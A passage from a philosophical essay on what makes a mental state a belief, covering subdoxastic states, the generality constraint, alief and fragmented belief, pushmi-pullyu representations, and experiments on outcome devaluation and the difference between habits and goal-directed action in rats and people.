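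Stich thinks we should decide whether early vision involves inference by comparing the processes that lead from the retina to a belief with those that lead from old beliefs to new ones, not by asking how natural the word "inference" sounds. The comparison is empirical, and he thinks the processes may well turn out to be alike. But he rejects Harman's assumption that only beliefs can take part in inference. If early vision involves inference, then states other than beliefs can be premises.

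Stich argues that his dispute with Harman is about more than whether Harman stretches the word "belief" or he himself stretches "inference". He says that if we followed Harman, we would soon need a new word for the states we now call beliefs, because they would still differ from retinal stimulations in access and integration.

Harman's own difficulties support this reply. If a stimulation of the retina is a belief, we should be able to say what the perceiver believes. Harman denies that she believes her retina is being stimulated, because most people know nothing about retinal stimulation. He suggests instead that the content may be impossible to put into words. Stich points out that any sentence we used to express it would face the same objection, because it would credit the perceiver with a belief that she couldn't report and could hardly use. He thinks the stimulation has an ordinary content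 that the perceiver doesn't believe.

Stich seems right about this. But if subdoxastic states can be premises too, taking part in *some* inference is not enough to make a state a belief. Whether it is a belief then depends on how widely it can combine with other states, which seems to be a matter of degree.

### Is conscious access what really matters?

Stich suspected that access and integration go together for a reason, but didn't know what it was. The philosopher Declan Smithies argues that access is fundamental. In a summary of his view, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (2019), he starts from a difference in how we assess people. Ana is irrational if she believes both *p* and its negation, but not if she believes that *p* is false while her language system stores *p*. He thinks only consciousness can explain why standards of rationality apply to beliefs but not to subdoxastic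 states. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to judge consciously that it is true when one considers the question.

Smithies tests this by separating access from integration. In his first case, Ana is disposed to judge that *p* whenever she considers it, and believes that if *p* then *q*, but has no tendency to infer *q*. Her failure to infer *q* seems irrational. Smithies argues that if her state commits her to drawing the inference, it must be a belief, even though it is isolated from her other beliefs.

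In the reverse case, Ana has no disposition to judge that *p*, but the *p* in her language system combines with her beliefs, and she finds herself concluding that Chomsky is mistaken. Her conclusion also seems irrational, because as far as she can tell she has no grounds for it. Smithies takes this to show that the state does not license her to infer anything, and so is not a belief, however well integrated it is.

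Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, objects that these descriptions leave out too much. In the first version, Ana may fail to infer *q* because something is interfering with an inference that her state would normally support. Smithies mentions people with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse but often don't draw the expected conclusions. Malmgren replies that the delusion very plausibly comes from damage to normal functions. A belief can be integrated in the relevant sense even if an injury keeps it from having its usual effects, much as someone with a broken arm can still be a good swimmer.

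If instead nothing is interfering, and human minds are built so that *p* cannot combine with anything else, it is much less clear that Ana is being irrational. Malmgren finds it implausible that rationality requires us to do what we could do only by rebuilding our minds. If she is right, Smithies's first case supports his view only when we leave out the details that would decide the case.

The second case also has a weakness. A detective may rightly conclude that the butler is lying because of a detail she noticed but can't recall. She may be in an awkward position if asked for her reasons, but it would be natural to say that she knows something she can't identify. The awkwardness could come from a gap in her knowledge of her own mind, so the case doesn't show that the state behind her conclusion is not a belief.

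Integration is also easier to look for in animals. Smithies accepts that animals can have knowledge, and he thinks birds gain it through conscious perception. But nobody can ask a bird to consider whether *p*, whereas we can at least test whether it combines two pieces of information.

### What conditioned signals lack

Lockery and Stich called conditioned states too coarse to be good models of human beliefs because human beliefs can be so precise. Oedipus, for example, believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry without believing that his mother would be, although Jocasta was his mother. A man can also believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond without any idea how to tell a diamond from a fake.

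Their main example is a bird that has learned to avoid monarch butterflies. Monarchs usually taste foul because of a substance they take in from milkweed. Viceroys look like monarchs but are harmless. A state of the trained bird, *C*, makes it avoid both. *C* therefore correlates with monarchs, with the wider class of monarchs and viceroys, and with the narrower class of foul-tasting monarchs that the bird learned from. Which of these does *C* represent?

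On Dretske's theory, *C* seems to represent only the foul-tasting monarchs, because only they explain why *C* came to cause avoidance. Lockery and Stich think this reasoning gives the wrong answer for a rat in a box where only some presses during the light bring food. The rat's state would represent only the flashes that came with food. But surely the rat has learned about the light, which is why it keeps pressing when no food comes.

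The alternative is that *C* represents whatever sets it off. Then it represents all the flashes, and the bird's state represents viceroys as well. But a state that represents whatever sets it off can never be wrong, and a belief must be able to be wrong.

This is a serious problem for Dretske, but mainly one about what *C* represents. Even if we settled that the bird's state has the rough content *nasty orange butterfly*, we could still ask whether the bird believes that there is a nasty orange butterfly in front of it, because a belief may have rough content.

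Inference connects the two questions. Oedipus's thoughts about Jocasta and about his mother differ in what follows from them. If he learned that his mother was dead, he would not conclude that Jocasta was. If a bird has only a single route from *C* to avoidance, we have no similar evidence about what it is thinking. If it could also infer that this butterfly might have come from the milkweed over there, because monarchs feed on milkweed, we would have much more reason to say that it was thinking about monarchs. So a state's isolation from inference may help explain why its content is so hard to determine.

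### Recombining the parts of a thought

So far *p* has been a single block. But thoughts seem to have parts, and many inferences depend on them. Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), proposed a requirement on thoughts that he called the *generality constraint*. Anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For a light and a fan, the possible thoughts form a small grid:

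| | ...is on | ...is off |
|---|---|---|
| **The light...** | The light is on | The light is off |
| **The fan...** | The fan is on | The fan is off |

Someone who can think that the light is on and that the fan is off must also be able to think that the light is off and that the fan is on. She needn't believe these other two thoughts or ever have considered them.

Evans argues that thinking the light is on uses two abilities, the ability to think of the light and the ability to think of something as being on. If these abilities are separate, the thinker can combine each of them with others. If a creature could be in only two of the four states, the one for the light's being on and the one for the fan's being off, we would have no reason to say that the first state had a part that stood for the light. It would just be a signal that occurs when the light is on. Drayson, in *The fragmented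 mind*, reports Evans's conclusion that someone who can't see how thoughts with the same concepts are connected does not really grasp either thought.

Dretske's conditions do not require a recruited indicator to have parts. The rat's *C* may be an unstructured signal, and if so, it fails the constraint however reliably it controls pressing.

*Invertebrate Minds* describes a strict version of the generality constraint, which requires a creature with certain concepts to be able to think *all* their possible combinations. Peter Carruthers thinks this is too demanding. He defends a weaker version, which requires a concept to combine with only some of the creature's other concepts. A bee that can represent flowers in one place and its hive in another can also represent flowers in a new place, so it meets the weaker version even if there are odd combinations it could never form. In *Invertebrate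 concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* (Carruthers 2012), he argues that the well-motivated versions of the constraint support the claim that invertebrates have concepts.

Elisabeth Camp also relaxes the requirement for animals. She ties conceptual thought to how flexibly an animal can recombine its representations and use them without their usual prompts. Both abilities can come in degrees.

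Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, argues against Carruthers that bees satisfy neither the generality constraint nor the conditions for having one particular concept rather than another. Part of the difficulty is that philosophers use the constraint for different purposes. As *Varieties of the generality constraint* points out, Evans introduced it as a limit on theories of human thought, and Christopher Peacocke used it in the same way. Carruthers and Camp use it to decide which creatures have concepts. A version strict enough to describe human thought may be a poor test of whether a bee thinks at all.

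Even the strict version doesn't guarantee inference. A visual system might represent red or green at any location, filling its whole grid, without inferring anything from the entries. Recombination makes many inferences possible, such as the one from "the fan is off" and "everything that is off is cool" to "the fan is cool", but the system still has to draw them.

### Human beliefs that fail to combine

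If integration were a strict requirement, many ordinary human beliefs would not meet it. In 2007 a glass walkway opened 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. People who stepped onto it trembled and clung to the sides, although they were sure it would hold. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) introduced the term *alief* for the state behind such reactions. An alief is associative, automatic and "arational", and it combines a way of representing something, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the walkway its content is roughly *long way down, not safe, get off*.

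Gendler's other cases include people who don't want to eat good chocolate fudge shaped like dog faeces, even though they know it is fudge. She also once borrowed cash because she had left her wallet in another city, then searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. She considers whether people in these cases are deceiving themselves, in doubt or forgetful. None of these explanations fits very well. She was looking for her wallet while thinking about having left it at home.

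Aliefs look isolated in much the way Stich described. If a visitor really believed the walkway was unsafe, she would warn the people behind her and conclude that the engineers had made a mistake. The trembling visitor does neither, and her fear leads to little besides sweating and grabbing the rail.

Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, doubts that we need a new kind of state to explain this. Someone who sincerely says that the races are equal but treats people differently by race might have an implicit belief that conflicts with what she says, or her behaviour might come from a subdoxastic state. Gendler would reply mainly by appealing to her view that beliefs can "turn on a dime" when the evidence changes, whereas aliefs change only with habit. Eric Schwitzgebel objects that our habits respond to evidence to a large extent, and that what we say often doesn't.

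Ordinary beliefs can be isolated too. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs rule out the third. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which came into action in different situations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this quite literally, and think the mind keeps beliefs in separate stores, so inconsistent beliefs can survive as long as nothing brings them together. Other philosophers, such as Andy Egan, Agustín Rayo and Adam Elga, say instead that what someone believes is relative to a context or purpose.

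Drayson notes a tension between this second approach and the generality constraint. If Lewis has his concept of Nassau Street only for some purposes, he can't combine it freely with everything else he can think about. But the constraint is about what someone is able to think, and Lewis evidently could put his three beliefs together, since he noticed the problem and wrote about it. Ana can't do this with her stored grammar, however long she tries.

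Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* gives a neater example. Many people can't think of a four-letter English word that ends in "-eny", but they can easily spell "deny". They have the information and can state it when asked in the right way, but they fail to use it when searching for the word. So a belief need not be ready to combine with every other belief.

He uses this against the view that only the states we can put into words, or judge consciously, are beliefs. If a belief had to be integrated with all other beliefs, ordinary spoken beliefs would not count, and if it only had to be integrated with a good number of them, he argues, some unspoken states would count too. He describes a rally in the 2006 Wimbledon final in which Roger Federer kept Rafael Nadal on one side with three backhands down the line, hit hard to the other side twice, and then finished the point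 at a sharp angle. Federer had no time to deliberate, but he was using what he knew about Nadal's speed and his own abilities, as well as what he saw of the ball.

The example shows that unspoken states can be sophisticated, but it is weaker evidence of integration than it looks. Depth perception also draws on many sources, including perspective, texture, shading and disparity, and Stich's point was that it uses them for only one kind of purpose. We would need to know whether the states behind Federer's shots could also contribute to other conclusions, such as how to advise a younger player.

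In another of Marley-Payne's cases, the state that guides behaviour is better integrated, though still only partly. Ben has heard that a bridge is closed, and he says so when asked, but he still sets off towards it on his way to work. He also takes his dry cleaning, because the old route, unlike the detour, passes the cleaner's. The state that guides his driving therefore also affects what he puts in the car, but not what he says about the bridge.

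### A threshold or a scale?

These cases make a sharp threshold hard to defend. Stich wrote only that subdoxastic states are "largely" isolated. But counting inferences would give the wrong results. A speaker's stored grammar helps her understand thousands of sentences a day, while her belief about her great-grandmother's birthplace may go unused for years. Thompson quotes Evans's observation that a speaker's stored knowledge of language is "not even potentially at the service of any other project". The variety of things a state could contribute to seems more important than how often it contributes.

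The variety of a state's inputs can also differ from the variety of its outputs. A state may take in information from many sources but pass it on to only one process, as in depth perception. Or it may pass information on widely but be hard to revise, like a teenager's belief about the job market that he would change if his friends corrected him but not if his parents said the same thing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make a similar point about access. A fully stored representation can still be available to more or fewer systems, or only under certain conditions. On their view, a person either has stored a belief or has not, though how well she can use it is a matter of degree.

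Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, says instead that someone who sincerely judges one thing but regularly acts as if another were true is in an "in-between" state, so that it is not quite right to say either that she believes what she judges or that she doesn't. This fits Ben rather well. Until he remembers the closure, a plain yes or no to "Does he believe that the bridge is closed?" will mislead someone about either his words or his driving.

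Malmgren suggests another way to keep inference important without a single cut-off. Belief may be a cluster of dispositions, such as to judge, to infer and to revise in response to evidence, with some required along with enough of the others. A version of this view seems to be the best answer available. Stored disparity would have too few of these dispositions to count as belief, while Lewis's beliefs about Princeton's streets would have plenty, despite their lapse. The walkway alief would be much closer to stored disparity, and Ben's state would be somewhere in the middle.

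### Inference and association

However much integration a thought needs, its links to other states have to be inferential, not just associative. *Association* links two states because they have often occurred together, or because both have been connected with the same reward or feeling, whereas inference links them because of how their contents are related. When someone hears "salt" and thinks of pepper, one thought has caused another, but the person hasn't inferred anything.

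Association and inference respond differently when we change the form of what someone learns. "There is no salt" makes people think of pepper about as readily as "there is salt" does. But from "the bottle is in the fridge or on the table", people can infer that it is on the table if we add "it isn't in the fridge", and not if we add "it is in the fridge". Inference also works on new subjects. Ana could reason from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" the first time she met the two claims, whereas an association between them would normally take time to form.

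A process can involve association in one respect and not in another. Thompson reports Eric Mandelbaum's distinction between three ways a bias might be associative. Someone might have acquired it by association, her thoughts might pass from one to the next by association, or the state itself might be just a link between two ideas, such as a group and a bad quality, with no claim about how they are related. A person could acquire a belief by association and then reason from it, so the origin of a state doesn't settle whether it takes part in inference.

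This makes some of the evidence about bias hard to interpret. Marley-Payne cites experiments in which people showed less implicit bias after seeing admired Black people and disliked white people, and a study in which white students became less biased while sharing a room with a Black student. He takes this as a sign that the states behind biased behaviour respond to evidence. They may well do so, but the same experiences would also weaken an old association and build a new one. A better test would tell people a new fact once, choosing one that bears on the bias only through an argument, and see whether their behaviour changed.

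Such a test is even harder to run on an animal. Suppose a rat learns that a tone comes before a light, and separately that the light comes before food. If it goes to the food tray when it hears the tone, it may have reasoned that food was coming, or the tone may just have reminded it of the light, which reminded it of food. Choosing by elimination looks like a better sign of inference. Suppose an animal knows that there is food in one of two cups, sees that the left one is empty, and goes straight to the right-hand one. It might only be avoiding the empty cup, so a careful experimenter would add a third cup whose contents the animal can't know. An animal that was only avoiding the empty cup would have no reason to prefer the right-hand cup to the third.

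## Must a thought combine with desires to produce action?

How people act on their beliefs depends on what they want. Many philosophers think this dependence is part of what makes a state a belief. If so, a state that always leads to the same response isn't a belief, however much information it carries.

### One belief, different acts

Suppose the woman with the drink in her fridge doesn't know where her guest is, then learns from a noise whether he is in the kitchen or the garden. She may want to talk to him or to avoid him. The table shows where she goes in each case. The last column shows where a simpler creature would go if its ears were connected to its legs so that each noise produced one fixed movement.

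| | Woman who wants to talk to him | Woman who wants to avoid him | Creature with a fixed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Noise from the kitchen** | Goes to the kitchen | Goes to the garden | Goes to the kitchen |
| **Noise from the garden** | Goes to the garden | Goes to the kitchen | Goes to the garden |

A woman walks into the garden because she believes her guest is in the kitchen and wants to avoid him. Neither the belief nor the desire alone determines where she goes. So a neighbour who sees her can't tell what she believes unless he knows what she wants.

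The simpler creature always goes towards the noise, just as the woman does when she wants to talk. We could say that it believes the guest is in the kitchen and that it always wants company, or equally that noises from the kitchen make it want to go there. Nothing about the creature favours one description over the other, so its state does not count as a belief rather than a desire.

Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, calls the woman's kind of flexibility the "holism" of intentional agency. An intentional agent can pursue the same end by different means and use the same perception for different ends. Hurley argues that this requires only coarse recombination, which many animals have even though they can't combine every piece of information with every other. An animal could therefore have this flexibility and still fall well short of the free inference Stich thought typical of beliefs.

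The argument allows for a real believer who has the same single desire all her life, because it is about what her states *could* do. A woman who only ever wanted company would always go towards the noise, and it would be odd to conclude that she had no beliefs. If one state represents where people are and another makes her seek them out, then losing her taste for company would change where she goes, even if she never does lose it. The simpler creature has no separate state to lose. So we may not be able to tell which kind an agent is by watching what it normally does. We have to change what it wants and see what happens.

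Even if the argument works, it shows only that the creature's state is neither a belief nor a desire, and there might be thoughts that are neither.

### Representations that describe and direct at once

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that many simple representations are undivided in this way. She begins with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which someone can use to say what to buy or to record what he has bought. If the list and the bag don't match, he should change what's in the bag in the first case and the list in the second. A shopping list is *directive* and an inventory is *descriptive*. Millikan thinks some representations are both at once, and she names them after the pushmi-pullyu, an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways.

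Millikan's first example is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. The call brings the chicks to the food, and hens go on making it because it has this effect. It is therefore directive, with a content something like *come here now and eat*. It is also descriptive, with a content like *here's food now*, because it benefits the chicks only if there is food where the hen is calling. Millikan assumes that the call leads a chick to run directly, without the chick first forming a belief about where the food is, consulting its desire to eat, and then working out what to do.

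For Millikan, the hen's call is a representation even if no separate desire is involved, because, like the frog's signal, it describes whatever condition has to hold for the animals that use it to succeed in the normal way. When a hen calls over bare ground, that condition doesn't hold, so the call is wrong whether or not any chick has a desire. The call also guides behaviour in some detail, since the chicks go to wherever the hen has found food, whether that is by the fence or by the barn.

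This seems enough to show that a signal can represent something without combining with desires, but it is less clear that it shows the signal is a thought. On Millikan's definitions, the state that makes us blink when something flies towards our eyes also seems to count as this kind of representation, with a content like *something's coming, shut them*. So does the state that makes a trained rat press a bar whenever a light comes on.

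Millikan sees a large gap between these signals and beliefs. Information about how things are and goals are useful to an animal only in combination. An animal that has beliefs and desires as separate states needs some way to put them together, which Millikan calls practical inference. It can then store facts it has no immediate use for, and have goals it doesn't yet know how to reach. She expects that beliefs and desires evolved later than pushmi-pullyu representations. So she agrees with the argument from the table about beliefs, but not with anyone who concludes that the simpler creature represents nothing.

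Honeybees are a harder case for Millikan. She treats a returning bee's dance as both a description of where nectar is and an instruction to other bees to go there. She considers evidence that the dance makes a bee mark the place on an inner map, and says that if the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there, the mark is a pushmi-pullyu representation too. But she also mentions evidence that a bee ignores the dance if it points to somewhere the bee knows to be a large body of water. The effect of the dance therefore depends on what else the bee has learned, although this still doesn't show that the bee could use the same mark to serve a different desire.

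Millikan suggests that human intentions may also be pushmi-pullyu representations, because an intention both guides what someone does and represents what she is going to do. If a man intends to see his dentist on Tuesday afternoon, the same state can get him to the surgery and stop him from arranging a meeting for that time. Millikan thinks it would be wasteful for the brain to keep a second copy of the information just for planning. If she is right, some states that everyone calls thoughts both describe and direct, so the chick can't fall short of thought simply because it lacks a state that only describes. It seems more important that the chick has only one use for the hen's call, whereas the man can use his intention in many different plans.

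In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that Millikan's claim about simple representations and the core of her theory of content together imply that *all* representations are pushmi-pullyu representations. The woman's belief about her guest would then be directive too, and Millikan couldn't use the distinction to explain how the woman differs from the chick. This may be a good objection to the theory of content, but the argument from the table doesn't need that theory, because it concerns what a state leads to when the agent's wants change.

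Some theories of the brain do not clearly separate belief from desire, even in people. They explain perception, thought and action as ways of reducing the mismatch between what an animal expects and what happens. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, point out that we ordinarily explain why a rat pulls a lever by saying that it believes food will come and wants food. They add that many theories in cognitive science likewise separate states that represent what is probable from states that represent what is valuable. They argue that the principle of reducing mismatch could leave important parts of behaviour unexplained.

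### Making the food unwanted

To find out whether a rat's lever pressing depends on what it wants, experimenters need to change what it wants without teaching it anything new about the lever. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this with two kinds of food. Hungry rats had to press a lever to get one food but got the other whatever they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. The experimenters then made one group averse to the food they had worked for and a control group averse to the free food. Making a reward unwanted is called *outcome devaluation*.

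In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) paired the sucrose pellets that rats had earned with illness induced by lithium chloride injections. After several pairings, the rats ate fewer pellets.

The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. This was essential because, if pellets had still come, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something disgusting, which would have weakened any simple learned response. Without pellets, they could rely only on their earlier training. In both experiments, the rats that had become averse to the earned food pressed less than those that had become averse to the free food.

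This is hard to explain as a side effect of illness, because both groups had been ill and had become averse to a food they had eaten during training. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The relevant difference was that only one group had become averse to the food the lever had produced.

The result is a problem for the simplest theory of how rewards work, Edward Thorndike's law of effect. According to Thorndike, a reward strengthens the connection between what the animal is sensing and the movement it has just made, but the connection contains no information about what the reward was. If the rats had learned only this connection, it would not have changed when the pellets later became disgusting. So the rats must have had some representation of what the lever produced, as well as a tendency to press it.

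A well-fed toad also responds less to prey, and that didn't seem to show much about the toad. But hunger could strengthen or weaken many of its responses at once, whereas devaluing a reward can have a quite specific effect. Balleine and colleagues describe experiments by Robert Rescorla in which rats pressed a lever for one reward and pulled a chain for another (food pellets and a sucrose solution). He paired one reward with illness and then let the rats choose between the lever and the chain, with no rewards available. They did less of whichever action had earned the reward paired with illness, which a general loss of appetite wouldn't explain.

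Psychologists call behaviour like this *goal-directed action*. It depends on a representation of what the behaviour will bring about and on how much the agent currently values that outcome. A *habit* is a learned response that a stimulus triggers regardless of how much the agent currently values the outcome. Dretske's theory of how a light comes to control a rat's pressing fits habits very well, since it requires only a connection that reward has strengthened.

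Rats that dislike the pellets usually press less, but they don't stop. Butterfill (2022, *Lecture 02*) calls this a "minor puzzle" in his course notes. If pressing is a habit, it shouldn't fall at all, and if it is goal-directed, it is unclear why any of it remains. He replies that a goal-directed process and a habitual one can produce a single action together. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a partial fall in pressing is consistent with almost any mixture of the two. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control*, which criticises the whole division, objects that recent versions lack a coherent theory of how the two systems work and interact.

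### How an action becomes a habit

In 1982, Christopher Adams reported that devaluing a food no longer reduces rats' lever pressing if they have had enough practice. He let some rats earn 100 food rewards by pressing a lever and others earn 500, then made some rats in each group averse to the food. After 100 rewards, the averse rats pressed less than the control rats, as in the earlier experiments. After 500, the aversion made no detectable difference.

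The well-practised rats still refused to eat the food, so they had acquired the aversion, but it did not affect their lever pressing. If we take these results at face value, the same movement by the same kind of animal can begin as a goal-directed action and become a habit. An observer who watched only the lever pressing would probably think that the rats with more practice wanted the food more.

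However, practice itself may not be what produces habits. Rescorla and Colwill (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, reported that sensitivity to devaluation can survive a lot of training. Dickinson suggested in 1985 that habits develop when an animal stops experiencing the correlation between how much it presses and how much food it gets. Early in training, a rat sometimes presses and gets food, and sometimes does something else and gets none. After hundreds of presses, it presses at a high, steady rate, so it rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press.

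Dickinson supported this with the finding that habits can develop after little training if the amount of food depends only weakly on how often the rat presses. For example, an experimenter can make one pellet available every minute or so, released by the next press. A rat that doubles its rate of pressing then gets hardly any more food.

A study of preschool children by Klossek and colleagues (2011) fits Dickinson's suggestion. The children performed two actions, each of which played a different cartoon clip. During training, one group could choose between the actions, while the other had only one available at a time. The researchers then showed the children one of the clips until they were tired of it. Afterwards, the children who had been given a choice preferred the action for the other clip, but the rest performed both actions equally often. Practice alone can't explain the difference,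 because the researchers had matched how often the two groups performed each action during training.

### Does the animal know what its action does?

Devaluation tests whether behaviour depends on a desire. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that we must also show that it depends on a belief before we explain it by the animal's beliefs and desires. Their *desire criterion* is that the behaviour depends on a desire for its outcome. Experimenters can test this by changing the value of the outcome. Their *belief criterion* is that the behaviour depends on a belief that it brings about the outcome, and experimenters can test this by changing the relation between the two.

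Heyes and Dickinson used an experiment by Wayne Hershberger (1986) to question the natural assumption that a chick running towards food wants the food and believes that running will get it there. Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a familiar food cup. If a chick ran towards the cup, the cup moved away twice as fast, and if the chick ran away, the cup followed it twice as fast. A chick could eat only by running away from the food. The chicks never learned this and kept chasing the cup.

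Their running evidently depended very little on what it achieved. In most places running towards food is a good way to get it, so an animal can do very well with a fixed tendency to approach food, without knowing why this works.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff criticised this argument, and favoured an approach to animal minds that pays more attention to evolution. A sympathiser might say that a chick has every reason to believe that approaching food works, and that it would be unwise to give up this belief because of a few minutes in a strange runway. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk psychology won't go away*, replied with evidence from *omission schedules*, in which an animal gets food if it holds back, but loses it if it approaches. If the animal were reasoning about what works, getting the food should encourage it to hold back again. Instead, getting the food makes it start approaching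 again.

This is a good answer to the suggestion that the animals are being sensibly cautious, but it doesn't show that they have no beliefs about food. A chick may know where the cup is and still be able to use this information only by running towards it. Heyes and Dickinson also said that no single experiment decisively refutes an explanation by beliefs and desires. They objected that Allen and Bekoff's approach protects such explanations from being refuted by any evidence.

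Cases like this also show why the devaluation test alone isn't enough. Hurley notes that a rat that has learned to approach the place where food usually arrives will approach less if the food has become associated with nausea. But it will keep approaching even if this stops the food from coming. Its behaviour therefore passes the devaluation test, because it depends on the food's value, even though it doesn't depend on what approaching achieves.

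Lever pressing provides better evidence. In an experiment by Balleine and Dickinson (1998), rats learned to get one food by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. The experimenters then gave them one of the foods whether or not they acted, so that the action that had earned it no longer made it more likely. The rats reduced that action more than the other. Both actions were still sometimes followed by food, so the rats seem to have been sensitive to how much each action changed their chance of getting it.

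In these contingency tests, the rat experiences the new arrangement while its behaviour is changing, so some of the change could come from habits weakening gradually as other behaviour gets rewarded. Devaluation avoids this problem because the rat never gets the food by pressing the lever once it finds the food disgusting. The two tests therefore support each other, since contingency tests check for the knowledge that simple approach doesn't involve, and devaluation makes it unlikely that a gradually changing habit explains everything.

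### Finding out that the food is disgusting

The woman who finds she no longer wants a drink can stay on the sofa straight away, but rats seem to need an extra step. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sucrose solution in a single session, and then made them ill. When the rats next saw the lever, they pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again since the illness. Making the sucrose signal illness was therefore not enough to reduce its value.

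Hunger works in a similar way. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for food pellets and then tested them when they were less hungry. The rats pressed just as much as before unless they had previously eaten the pellets while less hungry. A rat has to learn from experience what an outcome is worth to it in its present state before that value can affect its pressing. Balleine and Dickinson call this process *incentive learning*.

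Butterfill, in *Two kinds of purposive action*, thinks incentive learning is strong evidence that the rat acts for a purpose. A rat with an aversion to sucrose at first presses the lever as vigorously as one that likes sucrose, and it stops only after tasting sucrose again and finding it disgusting. If pressing depended on an association between the lever and sucrose, the aversion should reduce pressing immediately. Butterfill suggests that the rat presses at first because it still wants the sucrose and doesn't yet know about its aversion.

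His description fits the rat's behaviour well, but the argument against association seems too quick. Balleine and Dickinson's own explanation includes an association. They suggest that illness creates a hidden link between the sucrose and the processes that made the rat sick, so that tasting the sucrose again makes the rat feel bad and teaches it the new value. An associationist could accept all of this. The rat's behaviour does show that its aversion to the taste is separate from the value that guides its pressing, and here the value, not the aversion, plays the role of a desire.

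Rescorla's rats are an exception, because they avoided the action that led to the spoiled reward without tasting that reward again. Balleine and colleagues thought this might be because of how close each action was to the food. In their own apparatus, the rats had to press and then push open a panel to reach the food. Illness reduced their panel pushing immediately, but their pressing fell only after they had tasted the food again. Rescorla's rats had no panel to push, so the lever or the chain was the last thing they touched before eating.

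To test this idea, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, first for water and then, in one session, for sucrose. Half the rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and half did the opposite. Eight rats received lithium chloride, which causes illness, immediately after the sucrose session. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to have much effect on how they felt about the sucrose. In a test without rewards the next day, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats that had become ill right after the sucrose session performed the second action significantly less than the others.

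In another experiment, all the rats became ill immediately after the session, and half then tasted sucrose again while the rest tasted water. Tasting sucrose reduced the first action but did not affect the second, the one nearest the food. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the second action depends on a simpler process, like the one that makes a rat approach a place where food arrives, whereas the first depends on what the rat has learned about the value of the sucrose.

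In these experiments, the part of the behaviour that changes immediately after devaluation may be closer to a reflex than the part that takes longer to change, which may be closer to a desire. An immediate response is therefore not always a sign of more thought. Anyone who runs a devaluation test should ask how the new value comes to affect the action, as well as whether the action changes.

### Habits in people

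If habits develop in people as they seem to in Adams's rats, people who have practised an action enough should keep doing it after they stop wanting the result. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that this happens. Their participants pressed buttons for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days didn't.

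Other researchers have found this hard to repeat. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five attempts to produce habits in people through longer training. Two used versions of a task in which people learned to avoid something unpleasant, one used a task in which people had to stop responding for rewards that had lost their value, and two were attempts to repeat the experiment by Tricomi's group. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five.

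In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues at four laboratories published a preregistered experiment in which they also found no overall effect of the amount of training. Less stressed people seemed to become more habitual with practice, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

These failures don't show that people have no habits. In a cinema study described in Butterfill's notes, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more than others even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it. The notes also cite Schwabe and Wolf (2010) as evidence that stress affects the balance between goals and habits. Laboratory tasks may make it too easy for participants to think about what they are doing. Someone who has just been told that a reward is worthless has good reason to remember it, and usually plenty of time to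 do so.

In an experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019), people practised pressing particular keys in response to symbols, then had to learn new keys for some of the symbols. They did well when they could respond at their own pace. When they had only a few hundred milliseconds, those who had practised for four days often pressed the old key, while those with little practice made this mistake much less often. The habit was present even when people had time to respond correctly, but the slower goal-directed process normally corrected it before they pressed a key.

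But Hardwick's group changed which response was correct, not how much people wanted an outcome. Their result is good evidence that practice creates automatic responses, but only indirect evidence that those responses don't depend on the value of their outcomes. Devaluation tests have a different problem. If behaviour changes after devaluation, that is fairly good evidence of a representation of the outcome, but if it doesn't change, there may be several explanations. Someone who keeps pressing for a snack she doesn't want may have a strong habit, or she may just be failing to think about the snack. De Wit and colleagues suggest that this kind of failure explains why people with compulsive disorders do badly on such tests.

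### Could associations do the same work?

Suppose the sight of the lever makes a rat think of pellets, and that this thought makes it press because the two have often occurred together. If pellets then become disgusting, the thought of them might produce less pressing. The rat would pass the devaluation test without any idea that pressing *causes* pellets to arrive. *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* describes several theories of human action that include such a link from the thought of an outcome to a response. Some also include a link from the response to its outcome.

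*Hierarchical Action Control* describes a more elaborate theory, the associative-cybernetic model, which goes back to Thorndike. A stimulus first gives the animal an urge to make some movement. The urge brings to mind the movement's usual consequence, and the animal then makes the movement or holds back depending on how good or bad that consequence now seems. Only associations connect these stages. Edwin Guthrie complained that some rival theories left the animal "buried in thought", but this one explains how the process ends in action, because the urge to move is there from the beginning and needs only to be released.

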